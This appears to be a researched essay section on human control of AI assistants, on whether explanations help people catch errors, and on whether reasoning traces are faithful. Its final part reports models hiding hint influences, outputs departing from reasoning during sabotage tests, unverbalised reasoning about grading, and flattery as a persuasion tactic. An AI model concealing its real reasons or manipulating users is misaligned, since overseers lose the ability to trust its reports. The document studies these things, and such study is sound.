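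Maes replied that nobody could lay out the whole World Wide Web on a screen because it was too disorganised and changed all the time. Most of its users also had no training, and they would have to delegate, as busy people do with human assistants. One of the group's agents sold second-hand goods. Its owner might tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and wait most of two months before lowering the price.

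Some tasks aren't worth doing yourself even with a perfect interface. Maes said that if a car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, "I still wouldn't fix it". Someone who takes a car to a mechanic still controls whether it gets fixed, which matters more to them than the details of the repair. This is the best argument for delegation, and it applies to the receptionist, who doesn't want to spend her afternoon dragging appointments around a calendar.

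Maes and Shneiderman ended their debate closer than they began. Maes agreed that users must understand an agent, be able to bypass it and never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted that software could adapt "below the table" as long as its behaviour stayed predictable to the user, as a car's engine adjusts itself while the accelerator works as usual. Shneiderman's camera illustrated the need for predictability. Maes had suggested that its automatic focus was a kind of agent. The person using it to photograph the debate didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and nearly all the photographs came out blurred. Phone cameras automate more than that one did, but they let the user see a mistake in time to correct it.

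Maes thought much of the disagreement came from working on different problems. Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for untrained people in a disorganised environment and chose tasks where errors did little harm, such as suggesting a web page. The clinic's calendar would belong with Shneiderman's problems, since it is well organised and a mistake can harm a patient. But Shneiderman said in 1997 that natural language interfaces had not been a success, and they are now the usual way to direct an assistant. With a language model it is also harder to keep adaptation from affecting what the operator sees, because a slightly different wording of the same request can produce a different plan.

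### When to act, ask or wait

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), set out to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can start an action. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program developed at Microsoft that read a user's email and helped to schedule any meetings it mentioned. A classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut then filled in an appointment, asked the user, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value:

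Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Asking: p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

Waiting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

- p is the estimated probability that the user has the goal G, such as booking a meeting. ¬G means that she doesn't.
- A stands for acting, D for starting a dialogue and ¬A for doing nothing.
- u is the value of each outcome to the user, from 0 to 1. For example, u(A,¬G) is the value of an action she didn't want.

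Suppose a patient emails the clinic to say that Thursday is awkward, and the assistant could rebook the visit. These values are invented for the example:

| | Receptionist wants to rebook | She doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0.5p |

If p is 0.5, acting is worth 0.5, waiting 0.75 and asking 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If p is below 0.2, it should wait, because the value of waiting, 1 − 0.5p, is then more than 0.9. It should act without asking only if p is above 0.9.

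Now suppose she can undo an unwanted rebooking with one click, so its value rises from 0 to 0.6. Acting is then worth 0.6 + 0.4p, which is better than asking when p is above 0.75. Shneiderman recommends reversible actions for the sake of control, but they also justify giving the software more initiative.

Horvitz left much of this under the user's control. People could set LookOut's two thresholds, or tell it to act only when they clicked its icon. If LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. It waited longer before interrupting someone who was reading a long message, because data from several users showed that they preferred this.

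Current assistants use simpler versions of the rule. In a privacy experiment reported in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), one version of an agent sent messages automatically but asked for approval first when it detected information that might be sensitive.

Horvitz's probability concerns what the user wants, but misjudging that isn't always the main source of error. The clinic's assistant could be 99 percent sure, correctly, that the receptionist wants Thursday cleared and still move the wound check to the wrong week. The values in the calculation also describe outcomes for the user, but a bad date harms the patient most. A designer could include the quality of the plan and the harm to patients, but would then need good estimates of both.

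### Treating the assistant as a teammate

Research on human-AI teams extends the idea of shared initiative. A good colleague mentions without being asked that the nurse is away on Thursday, and notices when someone has misunderstood the plan. According to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), Klein and colleagues identified ten challenges in making automation a team player. One is maintaining common ground, the shared knowledge people use to coordinate their work. An assistant that met these challenges would be easier to work with than one that only followed orders.

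Shneiderman objects to calling a computer a teammate. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes the objection that the term encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do better. It also reports that most researchers in the field don't see AI as a tool, and that some of them criticise the examples chosen by advocates of that view. Shneiderman also worries about responsibility, and told Experiencing Data that "there's no such thing as an autonomous device" because someone always owns, starts and stops it.

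Advocates of teaming reply that teammates needn't have equal authority. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) points out that human teams have leaders too, and argues that an AI teammate should not take control from a person. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, with people keeping the leading role and final authority. These advocates therefore agree with Shneiderman that people should have the last word. The practical difference is how much an assistant should do or say without being asked, and Horvitz's rule is a better guide to that than the label "tool" or "teammate".

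*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites research in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. They were more likely to benefit when they could rely on the AI appropriately. The average result counts against the assumption that a team outperforms its members, and also against Shneiderman's expectation that high human control and high automation together improve performance.

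### Control over hundreds of steps

Most of Shneiderman's examples are devices with narrow jobs. Someone in a lift can express her whole goal with one button and follow the lift's progress on one display. Telling an assistant to "Clear Thursday" leaves far more unspecified, and the result is harder to take in. In his paper, Shneiderman also calls for research on how to measure control but doesn't offer a measure. He acknowledges that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have little to do, and that they may lose the skills they need when automation fails.

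Suppose the doctor takes a month's leave and the assistant has to move 240 appointments. For each one it reads the record, chooses a date, changes the calendar and texts the patient, which makes 960 steps in total. If the receptionist spent ten seconds approving each step, she would need two hours and forty minutes. She would formally control every step, but she would probably stop reading long before the end. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem for assistants that ask permission for important actions.

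Hornbæk and colleagues doubt that complete control is realistic, and think it could defeat the purpose of having an assistant. They describe a more flexible idea, sharing control as a rider does with a horse. On a familiar path the rider keeps a loose rein and chooses only the destination, but she can tighten the rein and guide each movement when the horse goes wrong. The receptionist could set the goal and some firm limits, as the owner of the CD set a lowest price, and take over individual visits that need more care.

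She also doesn't need the same control over every step. The assistant can do the first three steps for all 240 patients in a draft copy of the calendar, where she can undo anything. But she can't unsend the texts. If she presses stop after the assistant has sent 180, those patients already have their new dates, so the assistant should hold the texts until she releases them. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system that saves an email as a draft, which preserves human control, from one that sends it.

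That still leaves her with 240 dates to check. Shneiderman's displays from 1997 suggest a way to do it, since they let people see everything at once and then zoom in on whatever looks odd. The clinic could plot each visit by urgency and length of delay, so that urgent visits with long delays stood out in one corner. But if the assistant supplies the urgency scores and has underrated wound checks, those visits will appear among the routine ones and the display will hide the mistake. The plot would need information that doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement, such as each patient's surgery date.

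If nobody measures control, a supplier could add a stop button to the assistant and advertise it as highly controllable. A clinic could test that claim by planting ten wrong dates in a draft plan and counting how many the receptionist finds and corrects before she releases the texts.

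## Do explanations help people catch the assistant's mistakes?

Researchers test explanations by giving people an assistant that is sometimes wrong, showing its reasons to only some of them, and comparing how many of its mistakes each group catches. In most recent experiments, explanations made people follow the assistant more often, even when it was wrong. Explanations helped people catch its mistakes on only a few tasks.

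### Agreement and recovery

Agreement is how often people choose the assistant's answer when it is right. Recovery is how often they choose the correct answer when the assistant's is wrong. People whose reliance is calibrated score high on both.

If the assistant is right in a share q of cases, a person's overall accuracy is:

accuracy = q × agreement + (1 − q) × recovery

On the clinic's list, the assistant is right about eleven visits out of twelve, so q is 11/12. Suppose that over many such lists the receptionist approves 90 percent of the good moves and corrects 60 percent of the bad ones. She is then right 87.5 percent of the time. If the supplier adds explanations so convincing that she approves every move, her agreement rises to 100 percent and her accuracy to 91.7 percent, but her recovery falls to zero.

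When there are only two options, the sum of agreement and recovery shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows 80 percent of the right advice and 80 percent of the wrong advice has 80 percent agreement and 20 percent recovery, which add up to 100. A total above 100 means they follow right advice more often than wrong advice. With more options, recovery is harder because a person can reject the assistant's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one.

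### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement and recovery on two very different tasks. The participants, university students with a background in science or engineering, earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

In a preliminary experiment, explanations of an AI's answers made 27 students more confident but not more accurate. The students solved visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer both times. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected another model's output. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's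 answer, and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

Two larger experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. Each student worked on ten hard problems, and the AI was right on six of them. One experiment used the visual puzzles, and the other asked students to analyse short written arguments from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

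| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Written explanation from the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Written explanation from experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
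| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students without any help got 24.6 percent right, and those who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5 percent. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the answer did not significantly improve scores. Students who saw probabilities recovered from the AI's errors more than twice as often as those who saw written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .055). Some of that difference may also come from the puzzles themselves. The explanations came from Claude and the probabilities came from a network trained on these puzzles, so the researchers had to choose different puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60 percent.

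The probabilities were more useful when software acted on them. Cohen and colleagues calculated the results of a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's. This rule would have been right 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the AI alone. The calculation reused the answers of the 20 students who saw probabilities, so nobody has tried the rule on new people.

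On the logic questions, the AI's written explanations were clearly the best support. Their overall accuracy follows from the two measures:

0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.535 + 0.190 = 0.725

That is 24 points better than seeing the answer alone. Higher agreement accounts for 16 of those points and higher recovery for the other 8. The students also did better than the AI alone, which scored 60 percent, but when the AI was wrong, they still failed to find the right answer more than half the time. The paper reports the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gain in recovery is significant by itself.

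Explanations may have worked so much better here because a logic question and its explanation are both in words, while a student has to translate a written account of a puzzle back into shapes. Claude's explanations also gave reasons for only one answer to each puzzle, whereas ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about every option in each logic question. Students could therefore compare the case for the AI's choice with the case for the others, which may be what helped them. The probabilities were often spread across several options on the puzzles, but on the logic questions the model frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

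The paper's title comes from its first version, which claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. The results on logic questions didn't fit that claim, and the revised version drops it and concludes that no single form of support was always best. Students gave their highest trust ratings to probabilities on the puzzles and to the AI's explanations on the logic questions. Accuracy was also highest with these displays, so the ratings don't suggest that persuasion misled the students either.

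### Averages over many experiments

Groups of 20 are small, and experiments on this question often disagree. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an attempt to improve people's reliance worked, five found that it did harm, and six found no clear effect.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine studies that scored performance differently, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with an AI's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

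Who was better at the task did matter. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people working alone classified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI managed 73 percent, and people with the AI's help reached 90 percent. With fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a nurse might get more out of the clinic assistant's explanations than a receptionist would.

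Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared people who saw an AI's answer and an explanation with people who saw only the answer. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), enough to move a participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. When Haag excluded studies with a high risk of bias, the gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

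The kind of explanation didn't seem to matter much. Attributions improved accuracy by 0.11 standard deviations and examples of similar cases by 0.07, while counterfactuals made no measurable difference (−0.02). These figures did not differ significantly, so a supplier has little reason to expect that switching formats will make users more accurate.

Both meta-analyses pooled measures of overall performance. An average near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that higher agreement cancelled out lower recovery. More recent experiments have measured agreement and recovery separately, and they suggest that people do pay attention to explanations, but that this doesn't help them find errors.

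### More agreement, but not more recovery

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each participant saw 16 real listings with photographs and specifications, along with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The advice matched the correct answers, as decided by three car experts, 75 percent of the time. Half the participants also saw a short explanation.

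With explanations, people agreed with the AI more often when it was right (74.6 percent of the time, up from 69.9), but they were no better at spotting its errors. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the AI was right 75 percent of the time, accepting more of its advice still raised people's overall accuracy, by about 2.9 percentage points (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3).

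Every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the advice. The best group got 66.9 percent right, compared with the AI's 75 percent. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 percent, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one that the AI had reached from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. Mishra and colleagues expected conflicting verdicts to make people more cautious, but conflicts made no difference, and people treated a match as proof that the AI was right. With the extra verdicts, agreement rose from 69.8 to 74.7 percent and recovery fell from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The researchers had selected the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts matched, so a match was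 no reason to trust it. In ordinary use, a match might be a sign that the advice is right, so the participants' habit was not necessarily foolish.

In the experiments on apartment prices, too, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its largest error. More information about an AI's reasoning can make people less inclined to question the result.

### Sources and contradictions

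An explanation can also come with evidence from outside the assistant. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in the United States in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

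| What came with the answer | Agreement | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 89.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 95.4 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 105.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 103.0 |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. This is why the total for answers with no support is below 100. Explanations by themselves increased agreement but lowered recovery. They also reduced the share of participants inclined to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong, from 65.3 percent to 27.6 percent.

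Sources improved both measures, and recovery was highest when people had sources without an explanation. A designer who wanted the highest accuracy might still include both. If the same rates applied to an assistant that was right 95 percent of the time, people would get 77.1 percent of answers right with explanations and sources, compared with 71.3 percent with sources alone, but they would catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes. At those rates, adding an explanation to the sources raises overall accuracy when the assistant is right more than about 57 percent of the time. Overall accuracy would be the wrong goal for the clinic, where one missed error can harm a patient.

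Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't click them. People who click on links may be more careful anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

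Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the explanation contradicted itself, people recovered from 30.3 percent of the wrong answers and accepted the rest. The recovery rate was 16.7 percent for answers with consistent explanations. The researchers had not planned which explanations would contradict themselves, so the difference may be partly due to the questions.

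### Learning from feedback

In most experiments, participants never find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this hides what explanations can do. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included groups that learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

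People working with an AI tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when they had both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30), and did worse than the better of the two when they had explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). This may be because feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation go with right answers. But the interval around the positive figure runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. Also, no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern, although it held when Berger and colleagues allowed for the study characteristics in the original analysis.

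A later experiment did not find the benefit this pattern suggests. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Some got no explanation, and the rest got one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 cases, all participants found out whether they had been right.

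No style of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but did not increase reliance any further. The experiment shows that telling people the result after each case is not always enough to make explanations useful, at least over 20 cases. Marusich and colleagues had no group without feedback, so the experiment can't show whether feedback made explanations less harmful.

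Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of their answers with a language model. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the model had gained or lost.

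With feedback, people accepted the view of a previously helpful assistant 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the helpful assistant and 48 percent for the unhelpful one. So after four conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time, people were no less willing to accept its view unless someone had told them the answers. Conversations were also much more persuasive than a simple hint such as "The correct answer is: A", and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

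These participants learned whether an assistant was reliable in general, which is easier than learning which of its answers to reject. An operator who received feedback on the clinic's assistant would learn that it is right about eleven times out of twelve, which gives her a reason to approve the next list without much thought. To catch the mistake about the wound check, she would have to notice that the mistakes involve short visits after surgery, and at one mistake per list that could take months. The feedback may also come late or not at all, since a patient whose wound becomes infected might go straight to hospital.

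### Less trust without more editing

Making people more sceptical doesn't always change what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from scientific papers. It marks claims the papers don't support and shows what the answer left out. They tested it on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, who had to improve two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars exploration. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary citations for the other.

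PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. To measure reliance, the researchers counted the words each person added, deleted or replaced, divided this by the length of the longer version, and subtracted the result from 1, so someone who changed nothing would score 1. Average reliance did not differ significantly, at 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues think limited time and the effort of learning a new interface may have kept them from acting on their doubts.

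However, the number of edits doesn't reliably show whether people caught mistakes. A researcher who corrected three false figures and changed nothing else would score close to 1, while one who rewrote every sentence but kept the false figures would score much lower. The experiment shows that people trusted the model less without rewriting more of its text, but it can't show how many errors they missed.

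### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues, and Fok and Weld, propose that an explanation helps people catch mistakes when checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. When checking is just as hard, they suggest, people either do the task unaided or accept the answer, and a fluent explanation makes accepting it more attractive. Mishra and colleagues similarly cite research in which reliance depended more on whether people could verify a claim independently than on whether they had an explanation.

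The account fits most of the results on recovery, if we judge the cost of checking from what each task involved:

| What people saw | What they had to do to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for an answer to a visual puzzle | Turn the words back into shapes and work through much of the puzzle | 16.2% recovery |
| Comments on each option in a logic question | Compare them with a short text on the same screen | Recovery of 47.5%, against 27.5% with the answer alone |
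| An explanation that contradicted itself | Compare two statements in one paragraph | Recovery of 30.3%, against 16.7% with a consistent explanation |
| Links to sources, without an explanation | Open a page and find a fact | Recovery of 31.8%, against 21.8% with no links |
| Reasons for a verdict on a car's price | Look at the photographs and specifications, and know the market | Recovery of 37.7%, against 40.0% without reasons |
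| Reasons for predicting that a student would pass | Nothing in the table of facts could settle it | No gain in accuracy |

Ease of checking doesn't explain everything. The experts' explanations of the logic questions were also short and in plain words, so they should have been about as easy to check as the AI's. But recovery was 36.2 percent with the experts' explanations and 47.5 percent with the AI's, so the content of the explanations must have mattered too. Ease of checking also doesn't explain why most people never opened a link, even though that is much easier than researching the population of South America from scratch.

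Perhaps they had too little to gain from checking. The participants who saw those links received a fixed $3.75, and the people who judged used cars also received a fixed fee, while the students who did well on the logic questions earned money for each correct answer. But the students with written explanations of visual puzzles were paid for correct answers too and still did poorly, so a reward for accuracy seems unlikely to be enough when checking is hard.

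PaperTrail puts evidence beside each claim to make checking easier, but users found the interface harder to work with than ordinary citations. Adding evidence can make each check easier but still increase the total work, because there are more things to check.

None of these experiments compared the time needed to check an explanation with the time needed to do the task. The table's ratings of checking effort are judgements made after the results were known, which makes it easier to fit them to the results. A proper test would keep the task and the AI's answers the same and change only the effort of checking, for instance by showing some people the relevant passage from a source and giving others only a link to the whole document.

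At the clinic, the receptionist can easily check the explanation "next free slot with the same doctor" by opening the calendar, but confirming that the slot is free doesn't reveal that the wound check will be two weeks late. If the assistant instead wrote "hospital asked for a check within ten days" and the number of days since the hospital's request beside the proposed date, she could see the problem by comparing the two numbers.

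## Do explanations report what the system actually did?

An explanation can be easy to check and still misreport how the assistant reached its answer. For example, an assistant may reschedule a wound check and explain that it chose the next free slot with the same doctor. The receptionist can confirm that the slot fits that description, but the assistant may have put all the short visits last and then written a reason that fitted the date. If so, it will put next month's short visits last too.

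An explanation is plausible if the reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. It can be either one without the other. If an assistant explained that it delayed a wound check because "short visits go last", a nurse would think that was a terrible reason, but if the explanation was faithful, she would know what to fix.

### Why a convincing account can be false

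A language model writes one token at a time, computing each from the text so far. When the receptionist asks why it chose a date, it writes the explanation in the same way. The text it works from contains her question and its earlier answer, but no record of the calculations behind that answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection.

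Developers train models to write coherent, helpful text, and models tend to agree with the people they talk to. Both of these make a model's explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the demand for user-friendly explanations might even make them less faithful.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal activity found that it combined addition with something like a memorised table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method also gives 95, so checking the arithmetic could not reveal that the explanation was false.

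A reasoning trace is more likely to be faithful, because the model writes it before the answer and each step becomes part of the input for the next. But the answer doesn't have to follow from the steps. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres might wrongly calculate the third side as 16. The written steps would then give a perimeter of 33, but the model might add 13 instead of 16 and correctly answer 30.

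Barez and colleagues call a reasoning trace faithful if it identifies all the important causes of a decision and correctly describes how they led to it, even if it leaves out some internal calculations. Many researchers seem to assume that traces are faithful. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces, Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7 percent relied on traces as accounts of how a model works, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

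### The hint test

Researchers have no complete record of a model's reasoning to compare with its trace, but they can introduce something that influences the model's answer and check whether the trace mentions it.

Suppose the clinic's supplier writes 200 questions, each listing four visits and asking which should stay on Thursday. After the assistant answers them, the supplier asks each one again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "The practice manager thinks it's the travel vaccine."

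| Effect of the hint | Cases | Traces that acknowledge the manager's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | 150 | Not counted |
| The answer changes to the hinted visit | 40 | 12 |
| The answer changes to some other visit | 10 | Not counted |

The faithfulness rate is 12/40, or 30 percent. In the other 28 traces, the stated reasons omit the manager's opinion, even though it apparently produced the answer. The supplier leaves out the first group because a hint that made no difference doesn't need to appear in the trace, and the third because something other than the hint may have caused the change.

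Some of those 40 changes could be due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the supplier repeated the questions without the hint and four answers switched to the same wrong visits anyway, the hint would account for about 36 of the changes, and the rate would be nearer 33 percent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always came in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

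Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39 percent.

These two figures are still the best known, but later results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

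The rates also depended on the judging method. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether each trace relied on the hint, and compared its verdicts with those of a second method. The second method accepted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Faithfulness rate, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithfulness rate, second method |
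|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Many traces apparently mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as the model's own conclusion, which would explain why the two methods disagree so much about that hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test, and Young thinks this is partly because the new hints were more explicit. A faithfulness rate is therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but it isn't the probability that a particular explanation is true.

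Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that put social pressure on them, according to Sonnet's judgement. A receptionist who writes "I suppose the wound check can wait?" is giving the assistant such a hint. If the assistant agrees and offers a medical reason, she shouldn't treat that reason as an independent opinion.

The receptionist may also see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5 percent of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 percent of its traces and none of its final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though final answers are short and usually leave out most of the working. Either way, a note on her screen is likely to leave out influences that appear in the trace.

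Evidence about Anthropic's 2026 models is mixed. *Excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reports that in tests where models continued to compromise a piece of research, Claude Mythos Preview's output departed from its reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that the later Opus 4.8's written reasoning was a good reflection of what the model did next. It also found that Mythos 5 reasoned about being graded at significant rates, and that the model didn't put some of this reasoning into words. These findings don't show a trend, because the 65 percent figure covers only cases where the model was already misbehaving, while the other two findings come from broader assessments.

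Training can make reasoning traces reveal more about what influenced an answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a number puzzle in which seven models all abandoned the correct answer, 1, for the hinted answer, 0. The model trained with the paper's method wrote that the next number "should be 0 to match the provided answer." Its answer was still wrong, but anyone reading the trace could see why and ignore it.

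A high score on the hint test covers only the influences that researchers added, so a model that always mentions the professor could still conceal that it puts short visits last. Barez and colleagues also report Zaman and Srivastava's warning that the test can overstate unfaithfulness. For instance, a hint might only decide between two answers that the model already had reasons for, and the trace might report those reasons correctly.

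### When the model needs to write things down

Defenders of reasoning traces don't claim the traces are complete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, accepts that anyone reading them will miss some misbehaviour. It recommends reading them anyway, alongside other safety methods, because they may reveal that a model intends to misbehave.

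The best argument for this concerns difficult tasks. A model can do only limited calculation for each token, so if a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person does with long division. Copying a hint requires no intermediate steps, so the hint test covers a case where the model hardly needs its trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 study of "performative" traces, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

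Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much the written steps matter. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, falsified one step (by changing a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, that step had not determined the result. If it followed the false step to a wrong answer, the trace was doing some of the work. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model:

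| Task | Normal accuracy | Followed the false step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the maths problems and statements in the others. But when they also changed numbers in hard arithmetic problems, the model followed the false step 64.5 percent of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes similar findings from other research, in which answers depended more on the trace when problems needed more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason.

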